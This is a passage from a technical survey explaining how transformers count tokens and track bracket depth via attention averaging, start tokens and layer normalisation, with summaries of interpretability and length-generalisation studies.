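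A head can also count without a separate mean. Suppose it gives equal weight to the start token and to each of $k$ matching tokens, and almost none to anything else. The start token's share is then $1/(k+1)$, which determines $k$. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) proves that, with a start token, a feed-forward layer with one hidden neuron can compute the count from this kind of attention. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a trained model with a head that attends only to the start token and the tokens it has to count.

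*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proposes a way to count the copies of the token at the reading position. That token attends only to tokens identical to itself, so each of the $c$ copies gets a weight of about $1/c$, and a feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal of this weight to recover $c$. If a text contains two 4s, for example, each gets a weight of about 0.5, and the reciprocal is about 2. The weight can reach the feed-forward layer only through the average of the values. That average is the same for every $c$ if the values are identical, so at least one copy, such as the one at the reading position, must have a different value from the others.

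Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, construct a five-layer causal transformer with a start token and no position encodings that decides whether a text with many types of brackets is correctly nested. It computes each token's position from the start token, then finds the nesting depth by summing 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket. A later layer makes each closing bracket attend to the nearest opening bracket at the right depth. The model places layer normalisation inside the feed-forward layer, which is not standard. Hayakawa and Sato also show that, under an additional assumption, a causal mask can produce a substitute for the start token. Some such assumption is necessary because, without a start token or position encodings, the transformer gives the same output at every position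 in a text made of a single repeated token.

### Looking the total up

Both methods so far leave a multiplication or a division to a feed-forward layer. An attention score, however, is already a product of a query and a key, and Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Transducers*, use this to avoid the extra step. Suppose the total at some position is $p$, and a second head gives each position $j$ the score

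$$2pj - j^2 = p^2 - (j-p)^2 .$$

The score is highest at $j = p$. If the value at each position is its own number, the head returns $p$. This seems circular, because the query needs the total that the head is supposed to find. But dividing every score by $t$ does not move the peak, and it gives

$$\frac{2pj - j^2}{t} = 2\,m_t\,j - \frac1t\,j^2 .$$

The query now needs only the mean $m_t$ and the number $1/t$, and the key needs only $2j$ and $-j^2$. Suppose tokens 1, 3 and 4 of a four-token prefix are commas. The mean is 0.75 and $1/t$ is 0.25, so the scores at positions 0 to 4 are 0, 1.25, 2, 2.25 and 2. The head attends to position 3 and returns the correct count.

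The method works only if the total is the number of a position in the text. A count of tokens in the prefix always meets this condition, provided that there is a position 0 for a count of zero, so a causal head can find it. The sum of 2, 4, 9 and 1 is 16, but a text of four tokens has no position 16. The last position then gets the highest score, and the head wrongly returns 4. Strobl and colleagues use a second head without a causal mask and allow padding after the text to make room for larger totals. The head still returns the last position's number for any total beyond the padding.

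Average-hard attention selects position $p$ exactly, but a softmax head spreads its weight over nearby positions. With the scores above, the weight on position $j$ is proportional to $e^{-(j-p)^2/t}$, a bell curve centered on $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t/2}$, which is about 7 positions at $t = 100$ and 71 at $t = 10{,}000$. If the head only needs to return $p$ itself, the errors on the two sides largely cancel, except when $p$ is close to either end of the prefix. If it has to fetch something else stored at position $p$, it returns a mixture of the values stored at many positions.

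For stored values of 0 or 1, Yang and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ keeps the error below 1/4 if the top score leads all others by at least $\gamma$ and the text has at most $N$ tokens. A feed-forward layer can then remove the remaining error by rounding. Here the lead is $1/t$, so the multiplier is about 670 at 100 tokens. Strobl and colleagues store positions as fractions of the text length, which keeps the numbers small but shrinks the lead to roughly $1/n^3$ at the end of a text of length $n$. This raises the multiplier at 100 tokens to almost 7 million.

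*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) includes a factor of $\ln n$ in its definition of attention, where $n$ is the length of the text, because attention needs it to select sharply at unlimited lengths. That factor alone is enough only if the highest score's lead over the others does not shrink as the text grows.

### Comparing totals without recovering them

Many tasks do not require the total. To decide whether a text has more opening than closing brackets, a model only has to determine which total is larger. It stores both at the same position as fractions with the same denominator, so comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the totals.

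Yang and Chiang build a programming language on this principle. A program can count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them, and every program compiles into an ordinary softmax transformer. One example checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. It counts opening and closing brackets, marks every position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and counts the marks. The string is balanced if the two bracket counts are equal at the end and there are no marks. The table shows the program's steps on "())(", with each count stored divided by $t+1$.

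| Position $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| Closing ones ahead? | no | no | yes | no |
| Marks so far | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

At the last position the two counts are equal, but the count of marks is not zero, so the program rejects the string. The model never computes the numbers 2, 2 and 1.

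The same method works for comparisons with a fixed number. The number 5 becomes $5/(t+1)$, five times the start token's share, so a model can check whether a text has exactly five letters. The language can also recognise strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers. This method assumes that attention preserves only ratios, and uses the start token to make the necessary ratios available.

A comparison has to turn a tiny difference into a clear yes or no. Two different counts differ by at least 1, so their stored versions differ by at least $\varepsilon = 1/(t+1)$. If $x$ is the stored difference, the expression

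$$\max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x - \varepsilon)$$

is 0 when the first count is not larger and exactly $\varepsilon$ when it is. Yang and colleagues describe how layer normalisation can then amplify $\varepsilon$ to a fixed size. Because normalisation acts on the whole vector, every component has to be equally small first, and Yang and Chiang note that the procedure can overwrite stored counts. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* instead assumes feed-forward layers with a true step function, which ordinary ones can approximate as closely as desired at any fixed length.

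Implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the amplification. With a typical constant of $10^{-6}$, a vector whose components are all ±0.001 comes out at ±0.71 instead of ±1. Components of ±0.0001, which correspond to a difference of one at 10,000 tokens, come out at ±0.1.

Counts stored at different positions have different denominators, so a model cannot compare them directly. Strobl and colleagues point out that earlier constructions dealt with this by using non-standard layer normalisation or special position vectors. Yang and colleagues explain the version with normalisation. From the stored count $x/t$ and the number $1/t$, the model forms four components and normalises them:

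$$\left(\tfrac{x}{t},\, \tfrac1t,\, -\tfrac{x}{t},\, -\tfrac1t\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{x^2+1}}\;\bigl(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1\bigr).$$

The result depends on $x$ but not on $t$, so equal counts give equal vectors at every position. This holds only if the normalisation applies to these four components alone. Standard layer normalisation also includes the rest of the residual stream, so the scale varies from one position to the next.

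### How finely a model can store a count

Every method that divides by the start token's share depends on telling neighbouring shares apart. When $k$ tokens match, one more match changes the share by

$$\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2} = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)} .$$

One more match changes the start token's share by 0.17 at $k=1$, 0.0076 at $k=10$ and 0.0001 at $k=100$. This change shrinks roughly with the square of the count and does not depend on the length of the text. In a plain running mean over $t$ tokens, one more match changes the stored number by $1/t$, whatever the count. At 10,000 tokens, the start token's share is therefore more sensitive for counts up to 98, and the plain mean is more sensitive for larger counts.

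A head can shift this range by giving the start token a higher score than the matches. If its score leads theirs by $\ln w$, the start token counts as $w$ tokens, and its share is $w/(w+k)$. The share changes with $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{w}{(w+k)^2} ,$$

which for a given $k$ is largest when $w = k$, where it equals $1/(4k)$. The table shows how much the share changes when one more token matches.

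| Matches $k$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 10$ | $w = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.076 | 0.0097 |
| 10 | 0.0076 | 0.024 | 0.0082 |
| 100 | 0.000097 | 0.00082 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000098 | 0.000083 |

A start token needs an attention score only 4.6 higher than each other token's to get 100 times the weight. A heavier start token makes a head better at distinguishing large counts and worse at distinguishing small ones, so a model could cover a wide range with several heads that use different weights. Even with the best weight for each count, however, sensitivity falls as the count grows.

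Rounding also limits which counts can be recovered. If a single coordinate stores $1/(k+1)$, neighbouring counts can round to the same number above about 1,450 in the standard 16-bit format, and above about 180 in bfloat16, which has a wider range but fewer significant digits. A model can distinguish larger counts by spreading each count over several coordinates. Separating all counts from zero to a million takes 20 bits, and Chiang lists several theoretical results that assume numbers whose length in bits grows in proportion to $\ln n$, which is enough to tell the counts apart. Keeping every average exact can take far more bits. For average-hard attention in a model with $L$ layers, Chiang's bound grows like $n^L$ bits.

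The feed-forward layer that converts shares into counts also amplifies errors. As the count goes from $k$ to $k+1$, the layer's output must rise by 1 while its input changes by only $1/((k+1)(k+2))$. At $k=100$, it multiplies any error in the share by about 10,000, so an error of 0.0001 changes the answer by about one.

Some of that error comes from the other tokens, because a softmax head gives every token some weight. If each match scores $d$ higher than every non-matching token, the $n-k$ non-matching tokens together count as $(n-k)\,e^{-d}$ extra matches. When $d = 10$, a thousand such tokens add about 0.05 to the count, and a hundred thousand add about 4.5.

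### What layer normalisation does to a large total

A model could also recover the total once and keep it as a plain number in one direction of the residual stream. Layer normalisation then gets in the way. Suppose that the total is $p$ and that everything else in the vector has length $L$. The next layer receives only the direction of the whole vector, and raising $p$ by one turns that direction by about

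$$\frac{L}{L^2 + p^2}$$

radians. With $L = 10$, going from 10 to 11 turns the vector by 2.7 degrees, from 100 to 101 by 0.06 degrees, and from 1,000 to 1,001 by 0.0006 degrees. The turn is largest when $L = p$, just as the start token works best when its weight equals the count. In both cases the model compares the count with a reference, and the comparison is most sensitive when the two are of similar size.

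A large total also makes normalisation shrink everything else in the vector. With $p = 1{,}000$ and $L = 10$, everything else is 1% of the size it would have if the total were zero. Storing the mean avoids this, but the means for neighbouring counts are only $1/t$ apart.

Normalisation can also help, as it does in Yang and Chiang's comparisons. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) studies attention models that have no feed-forward layer and read the count off with a linear map. Without normalisation, such a model can count only if the size of its parameters grows with the length of the text. The paper gives the required growth rate for each placement of layer normalisation.

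A simple output layer shows where such growth comes from. Let $z$ be the start token's share and $z_k = 1/(k+1)$ its correct value for the count $k$. If the layer scores each possible answer $k$ as $2 z_k z - z_k^2$, the right answer gets the highest score, for the same reason that the lookup head finds the right position. Its lead over the next count is only $1/((k+1)(k+2))^2$. The layer must multiply its scores by about 17,000 at $k = 10$ and about 100 million at $k = 100$ to raise this lead to 1, which makes the right answer clearly more probable than the next count.

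### Why counting can fail beyond the training length

A model that counts correctly on every length in its training data may still fail on longer texts. One reason is that many transformers cannot represent an unlimited total. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that if the position vectors are bounded, every number inside the network stays below some fixed limit, however long the text. A raw total can grow past any fixed limit, so the model must either store something bounded, such as a fraction, or work only up to some maximum length.

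Multiplying the mean by the position fails for another reason. Leaving layer normalisation aside, each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer computes $\max(0,\, a m + b t + c)$, where the mean $m$ lies between 0 and 1. If $b$ is not zero, the term $bt$ outweighs the others once $t$ is large enough, and the unit then stays either active or inactive. From that point on, the layer's output rises with $t$ at the same rate for every mean. The true total rises at the rate $m$, so on arbitrarily long texts the layer can be right for at most one value of the mean.

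Counts read from the start token's share have an upper limit. Suppose a feed-forward layer converts $1/(k+1)$ into $k$ by joining the correct points with straight lines, up to the largest count $N$ in training, and extends the last line to larger counts. As the count grows, the share falls towards zero and the output approaches $2N$ without reaching it. With $N = 50$, the layer outputs about 75 when the true count is 100, and about 87 when it is 200.

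Looking up a position depends on the exact shape of the attention scores. Zhu and Chiang trained models to return the digit at a given position, and analysed how much of the parameter space solves this task exactly up to length $n$. This volume shrinks like $1/n^3$ for their original model and like $1/n$ for the version that normalises the quadratic part of the query. Going from the longest training strings, of 51 digits, to test strings of 511 therefore reduces it by a factor of about 1,000 for the original model and about 10 for the normalised version, which fits the normalised version's higher accuracy on long strings. Training on maximum lengths from 11 to 41 digits gave similar results.

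Yang and Chiang's comparisons are the exception, because a compiled program uses the same weights at every length and is correct for all of them in exact arithmetic. Only rounding and the constant inside layer normalisation limit it. Training may not produce such a program.

A more drastic solution is to remove the averaging. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) studies counting the cells of each colour in a grid. The simplest parallel method represents each cell as a vector with a single 1 that marks its colour, then adds the vectors. A standard transformer layer must be modified to do this. According to *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, the earlier paper found that softmax averaging and layer normalisation were the obstacles, and that a small model with neither counted correctly on larger inputs than any it had trained on.

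## What small transformers learn: brackets and token counts

Yang and Chiang's program proves that a transformer can check brackets by comparing proportions, but they compiled the transformer's weights rather than training them. To study what training produces, researchers often use small models and simple tasks, such as matching brackets or counting tokens, where they can calculate every quantity the model might need and look for it inside the model.

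### A bracket classifier that works with proportions

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed the inner workings of a transformer that labels strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole string. It outputs its answer at a start token in front of the brackets, and it is correct on 99.99% of random strings.

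A programmer would probably use a counter. Reading from right to left, the program adds one for each closing bracket and subtracts one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. The model also works from right to left, probably because it gives its verdict at the left end. Instead of a counter, it tracks $p_i$, the share of opening brackets among all brackets from position $i$ to the end of the string. If that suffix has $o_i$ opening and $c_i$ closing brackets, then

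$$p_i = \frac{o_i}{o_i + c_i} \le \frac12 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad o_i \le c_i .$$

The share gives the counter's sign but not its size, and the sign is enough to test whether a string is balanced. A string is balanced exactly when $p_1 = 1/2$ and no $p_i$ is above 1/2. Both strings in the table have three brackets of each kind.

| Position $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
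| Balanced string | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| $p_i$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unbalanced string | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| $p_i$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second string fails at position 4, because two of its last three brackets are opening ones.

Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer, computes these shares. When it reads from an opening bracket, its attention scores hardly depend on whether the other tokens are opening or closing brackets. It spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and all later ones, which makes it a running-mean head in mirror image. After the value and output matrices, every opening bracket contributes almost the same vector, $h_{\text{open}}$, wherever it stands, and every closing bracket contributes almost the same $h_{\text{close}}$. The head therefore writes

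$$p_i\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\,h_{\text{close}} = \frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2} .$$

The two vectors are almost exactly opposite (cosine similarity −0.995), so the first term nearly vanishes, leaving a single direction that stores $2p_i - 1$. This value is positive when the string fails the test at position $i$, so the feed-forward layers of the first two blocks only have to check its sign.

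The last layer gathers the results at the start token. Its head 2.1 attends mostly to positions that fail the test. A plain mean would work less well, because one failure among 40 positions would contribute only 1/40 of the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use what head 0.0 wrote at the first bracket to check whether the whole string has as many opening as closing brackets. They also check that the first bracket is an opening one, which is redundant because any string that starts with a closing bracket fails one of the other tests.

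Head 0.0 also gives a fraction $b$ of its attention to the brackets before position $i$, so it stores a mixture of the two shares, $b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_i$. In a string with equal numbers of both brackets, this mixture still falls on the same side of 1/2 as $p_i$. A plain average over all $n$ brackets would equal 1/2 and give the earlier ones a weight of $(i-1)/n$. The head gives them less weight than that, which moves the mixture from 1/2 toward $p_i$. In the unbalanced string above, the share is 1/3 before position 4 and 2/3 from there on, so with $b = 0.2$ the head would store 0.6. The mixture can give the wrong result for strings with unequal numbers, but those strings fail the other test.

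### How much of the classifier this explains

The Redwood researchers checked their account with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations inside a model with activations from other inputs. If a head's output encodes only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, then replacing its output on one such string with its output on another should not change the model's performance. They scored each claim by the percentage of performance that remained after the replacements, where 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is its loss of 4.30 when the labels are randomly shuffled.

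| Claim about the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers, and head 2.1 checks every suffix | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also depend on head 0.0's output at the first bracket | 88% |
| Head 2.1 uses only the result of the test at each position | 77% |
| The same, with the test applied to the mixture that head 0.0 really stores | 84% |
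| All the detailed claims together | 72% |

The 88% scores are barely better than a constant guess. Only 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", whatever the input, would have a loss of about 0.57, or a score of 87% on the same scale. The combined explanation, with a loss of 1.22, does worse than this constant guess.

The researchers acknowledged the problem for the combined result and said they should have included the comparison. They argued that the result was still meaningful because the altered model remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. Recalibrating its answers would probably lower the loss a lot. The accuracy figures partly support this. When they kept only the part of head 0.0's output that lies along the predicted direction and replaced the rest with output from other strings, the model was right 87%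 of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Head 2.1 remains the weak point, since it can recognise some unbalanced strings from positions where the test passes. The evidence for head 0.0 is stronger because it includes direct measurements of the attention pattern and the two vectors as well as the scores.

### Nesting depth as a mean

The Redwood model's input is only brackets, but language models have to track brackets within other text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) shows how one small model at OpenAI does this. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes computations much easier to trace. For a given task, they deleted every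 part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with the same loss.

One of the tasks was to close a Python list. A flat list needs one closing bracket and a row in a nested list needs two, which the model writes as a single token. The model solves this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening square bracket writes to three components of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
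2. A head in layer 2 adds the detectors together in its value vector. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends uniformly and writes the mean of the detector over all the text so far.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this mean as its query. When the mean is small, an attention sink gets nearly all the weight and the head writes almost nothing. When the mean is large, the other scores exceed the sink's, and the head writes a signal for the double bracket.

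The second step is a simple running mean, which the model learned from ordinary code. The third step uses a softmax as a yes-or-no switch, with the sink's score as the threshold.

This explanation predicts two ways to make the model choose the wrong bracket, and Gao and colleagues confirmed both. The layer 2 head averages over everything before it, so a stray opening bracket in a comment above the list raises the mean. With such a comment, the model closed a flat list with a double bracket. The mean also shrinks as the list gets longer (dilution), and on long nested lists the model wrongly preferred a single bracket. Its errors closely followed the size of the stored mean. They ran this test on the whole model, not just the part they had isolated, using lists of up to about 70 elements.

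Dilution is hard to avoid with this method. Suppose the model answers "nested" whenever the share of opening brackets exceeds 0.05. It then classifies a nested list with two opening brackets correctly only if the text has fewer than 40 tokens, and a flat list with one opening bracket correctly only if the text has more than 20. Any other fixed threshold also works for both kinds of list only within a twofold range of lengths. Yang and Chiang's programs avoid this problem by comparing a mean with a multiple of the start token's share, which shrinks at the same rate as the mean when the text gets longer. The OpenAI model compares the mean with a fixed score. Training on typical code seems to have produced a method that works at typical lengths.

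Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit and say only that they are "reasonably confident" of the bracket circuit. Their description covers its main steps but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that are also involved. They also tested whether findings in sparse models carry over to an ordinary model, by linking the two and editing one through the other. The edits had the expected effect for closing quotation marks and partly for placing colons, but the researchers did not try this with the bracket circuit.

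### Whether models use the depth that probes find

A researcher can often read nesting depth from a model's activations with a linear probe, but this does not prove that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using 20 kinds of brackets nested up to 10 deep. Their models had two layers with one head each and were asked to predict the next token. To predict a closing bracket, a model had to match the kind of the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The models did this almost perfectly even when the two brackets were at least 10 tokens apart.

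A depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, the probe recovered depth more accurately, yet removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. In the second layer, each closing bracket gave at least 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy fell by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The second layer's head is therefore a copying head, and the prediction depends on what it copies.

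Depth may still play a part. To find the right opening bracket, the model must tell it apart from those already closed, and Hayakawa and Sato's hand-built model uses depth to do this. The probes read the residual stream at the final block, after the second layer's attention has copied the bracket. Removing depth there shows that the last step doesn't need it, but doesn't show whether the attention step did.

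An additional experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the model did use depth. When they removed the directions found by their probes from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no control with random directions for this test, which matters because removing eight random directions from the residual stream had already lowered accuracy by 0.485. Still, the result fits a model that uses a rough measure of depth only to choose where to attend. The first layer's attention is spread widely, as it would be in a head that averages over brackets, but they did not test whether that layer computes the depth.

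The task also limits what the experiment can show about counting. Choosing the right kind of bracket requires copying one token, whereas the Redwood task, with only one kind of bracket, can be solved only by keeping track of quantities. In one of the experiment's training runs, the model did the copying in the first layer instead of the second, so the same task does not always lead to the same circuit.

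### Counting copies of a token

Counting tasks isolate the effect of attention weights that sum to one. *Counting in Small Transformers* trained one-layer models with a single head to output, at each position, how many times the token there occurs in the whole sequence. For the sequence A B D D B B, the correct answers are 1 3 2 2 3 3. The sequences had 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and the models had no causal mask or position encodings. The table shows how many hidden neurons the feed-forward layer needed when the embeddings had at least 32 dimensions, enough to give every token its own independent direction.

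| Attention | Start token | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| No softmax | No | 1 |
| No softmax | Yes | 1 |
| Softmax | Yes | 1 |
| Softmax | No | 32 |

Without the softmax, a model can count using one direction that all tokens share. Suppose every token's vector has a 1 in that direction. If the attention weight is 1 for a matching token and 0.1 for any other, three matches among ten tokens give $3 + 0.7 = 3.7$ in that direction, and four give $4 + 0.6 = 4.6$. One neuron can read the count from this number. With the softmax, the result in that direction is always 1, whatever the sequence contains. A start token fixes this because its vector doesn't need to have a 1 in that direction.

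The trained models behave as this argument predicts. One model, with a softmax, a start token, and two hidden neurons, was right 99.9% of the time, and its attention on the start token varied with the count. To check that the feed-forward layer relied on this attention, the researchers fed the layer artificial mixtures of embeddings. Its answer changed with the start token's share of the mixture and hardly at all with which other tokens they mixed in.

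A softmax model without a start token has to solve the task differently. It can still store each token's share of the sequence in that token's own direction, so the head's output at a B contains the shares of A, B and D side by side. The feed-forward layer then has to pick out the share of B, and it needs a separate neuron for every token in the vocabulary to do so. The neuron for token $u$ computes

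$$\max(0,\; x' \cdot e_u - 1) ,$$

where $e_u$ is the token's embedding and $x'$ is the sum of the position's own embedding and the head's output. If the position holds token $u$, its own embedding contributes 1 and the neuron returns the share of $u$. Otherwise the share alone is below 1 and the neuron returns zero. In the example, the neuron for B returns 0.5 at each B, and 0.5 of six tokens is three. This last step works only because the model knows the length of the sequence, which was the same throughout training.

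The softmax also helps because real vocabularies are far larger than the residual stream. Tokens therefore can't all have independent directions, and a head without a softmax also picks up tokens with embeddings similar to the counted token's. A softmax with large enough scores suppresses them. With a start token and one hidden neuron, the paper's construction for 32 tokens needs embeddings of only about 8 dimensions with a softmax, against 30 without one. However, the scores have to grow with the length of the sequence, and according to the paper, numerical errors may spoil the solution for long sequences.

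### Removing the softmax and layer normalisation

In the grid task of *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, a one-layer model had to replace each cell with the number of cells of the same colour. The models trained on grids of up to 6 by 6 cells. The accuracy figures in the table are the share of grids in which every number is right.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
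|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 25% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| No softmax, no layer normalisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalisation in the attention layer only | 100% | 99% | 81% | 46% | 34% |
| No softmax, normalisation in the feed-forward layer only | 97% | 75% | 41% | 28% | 34% |

The model without either step was still perfect on grids of 100 by 100 cells. It learned to give each cell of the same colour a weight of about 0.23 and all others almost zero. Three red cells then give a total of 0.69 and five give 1.15, and a single linear layer divides by 0.23 to recover the count. A softmax would make both totals 1, so the count would be lost.

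The standard model failed even on grid sizes it had trained on, although it had thousands of hidden neurons for only ten colours. This seems to conflict with *Counting in Small Transformers*, which found that a softmax model without a start token could count if it had enough hidden neurons. The difference is probably that the grids varied in size. When every sequence has ten tokens, a share of 0.5 always means a count of five, but in grids of 1 to 36 cells it can mean any count from one to eighteen.

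The paper concludes that standard transformers cannot learn to count in a way that generalises, but its experiments support this only for one-layer models with no start token to reveal the number of cells. None of the models tested kept the softmax without layer normalisation, so the results don't show how much the softmax alone would hurt performance on larger grids. The standard model also had a larger, nonlinear feed-forward part, while the other three had a single linear layer.

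The harm from layer normalisation is easier to isolate, because the last three rows differ only in its position. When normalisation followed the feed-forward layer, the model had to produce vectors that still held the right count after being divided by their standard deviation. It learned to keep that standard deviation near 0.001, so that a learned multiplier could undo the division. On larger grids, the standard deviation drifted from this value and the counts came out wrong. Layer normalisation also hurt generalisation on a task without counting. A feed-forward network trained to copy numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 was tested on numbers between −1 and 1. Its mean squared error was 0.00008 without layer normalisation and 0.11 with it.

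Normalisation can help a model handle longer inputs. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), models that normalised after attention could do this after training on inputs of only three or more tokens. Their task appears to ask which members of a fixed set are missing from the input. Normalisation likely helps here because the task depends on whether a token's share is zero, not on how large it is. Averaging shrinks every nonzero share as the input grows, and rescaling makes these shares easy to tell from zero again. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* also reports that rescaling keeps a counting model's output confident at every length. Normalisation therefore helps when a task needs ratios, but it interferes when a model must output a raw total.

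### The start token and longer texts

The models so far could all read the whole input. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained causal transformers of one to four layers, built like GPT-2, to count as they read. In the simplest task, the input is one letter repeated, and the model must output 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Models with rotary encoding or no position encoding scored 2% on the lengths they trained on, however many layers they had. The training sequences had 50 tokens, so 2% is one correct answer per sequence. Gelberg and colleagues' proof for identical tokens predicts this score, because a model that gives the same output at every position can be right only once. Rotary encoding doesn't help because it leaves the values identical. Adding a start token raised both kinds of model to 100%, even with one layer. Models that add position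 vectors to the embeddings reached 100% without a start token.

All of these models scored 0% on positions 51 to 100, with or without a start token. One obvious reason is that they had never had to link the words for larger numbers to a quantity. Chang and Bisk therefore modified the task so that each sequence began with a number, such as 45, and the model had to count on from there. The models saw every number up to 100 in training, but never more than 50 letters in a row. Four-layer models with rotary encoding then reached 98.9% on sequences of up to 100 letters, but accuracy fell to 22% on sequences of up to 200.

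Chang and Bisk also report the best of five training runs, which makes the less reliable models look better than they typically are. A two-layer model with sinusoidal position vectors scored 78.7% on the modified task in its best run, but its median score was 2.0%. A single-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that can keep a running total in the state it carries from one token to the next, scored 100% on this and every other counting task in the comparison.

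The start token does help with longer sequences when the counts stay small. In another task, the sequences contained ten different tokens in random order, and the model had to report at each position how many copies of that token it had seen so far. No count exceeded ten, even in the longer test sequences. The table gives the accuracy of one-layer models on positions 51 to 100 after training on sequences of 50.

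| Position encoding | Without start token | With start token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 99.5% |
| Learned vectors | 10.6% | 99.4% |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| A single number | 61.3% | 98.3% |
| Rotary | 29.9% | 68.2% |

Chang and Bisk propose that the models compute two means at each position, the start token's share $1/n$ and the matching tokens' share $k/n$, and that a feed-forward layer divides the second by the first to get the total $k$. Their evidence is indirect. Without a start token, models with no position encoding needed a second layer to do well. Another experiment showed that such a model can recognise the first token of a varied sequence with the causal mask alone, because attention mixes every other token's vector with earlier ones. An extra layer would therefore let the first token stand in for the start token.

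The method needs a head to attend equally to all copies of a token, wherever they are, and rotary encoding makes this difficult. In the trained models, the attention scores for a given pair of tokens varied most with position under rotary encoding and least with learned position vectors. A head that favours recent copies computes a recency-weighted mean instead of a selective one, so its output depends on the positions of the copies as well as their number. This result matters more than the others in the table because most current large models use rotary encoding, although a model with many layers and heads may be able to work around the problem.

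### Which counting programs training finds

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the latest test of such methods, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compare several theories of what transformers can do. They trained small transformers on sequences of 8 to 32 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 256. They used three model sizes and nine kinds of position encoding, and trained each of the 27 combinations five times.

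Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros only requires comparing the share of ones with the share of zeros, which have the same denominator. The models learned to do this and generalised to 256 tokens. The result contradicts theories based on unique-hard attention, which cannot make this comparison.

A transformer should also be able to handle brackets of one kind at any length, with no limit on depth, because Yang and Chiang's counting program does. In training, only one of the 27 configurations learned to do this, and only in one of its five runs. That configuration had a start token and no position encoding, as the program does. Altabaa and colleagues point out the connection, but a single successful run doesn't show whether the model works the same way inside.

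The same study also tested parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Comparing shares doesn't help here, because adding a single one always changes the answer. The models could not fit even their training data. With 65,536 training examples and strings of only eight digits, training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs, while guessing gives about 50%. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that solves parity, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure more to the training process than to any limit on what the architecture can represent.

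## Predicting from frequencies in the context

The tasks so far required a total or a comparison between totals, and models had to work around the division in the softmax. Prediction often requires a frequency instead. For example, to predict what follows "New" in a document, a model can benefit from using the fraction of earlier occurrences of "New" that were followed by "York", and an attention head can output that fraction directly.

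Researchers study prediction from frequencies with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A chain on the letters a and b has two unknown numbers, the probability that a follows an a and the probability that a follows a b. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such chains, drawing new probabilities at random for every sequence. The models therefore could not store the probabilities in their weights and had to estimate them from each sequence.

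### The statistical induction head

The solution needs two attention layers. It extends the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that came after it. The statistical version averages over all earlier copies. Represent each token by a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 that shows which token it is, so that a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1). The computation then has three steps:

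1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its token into a separate part of the residual stream. Each position now holds its own token and a mark, which is the token before it.
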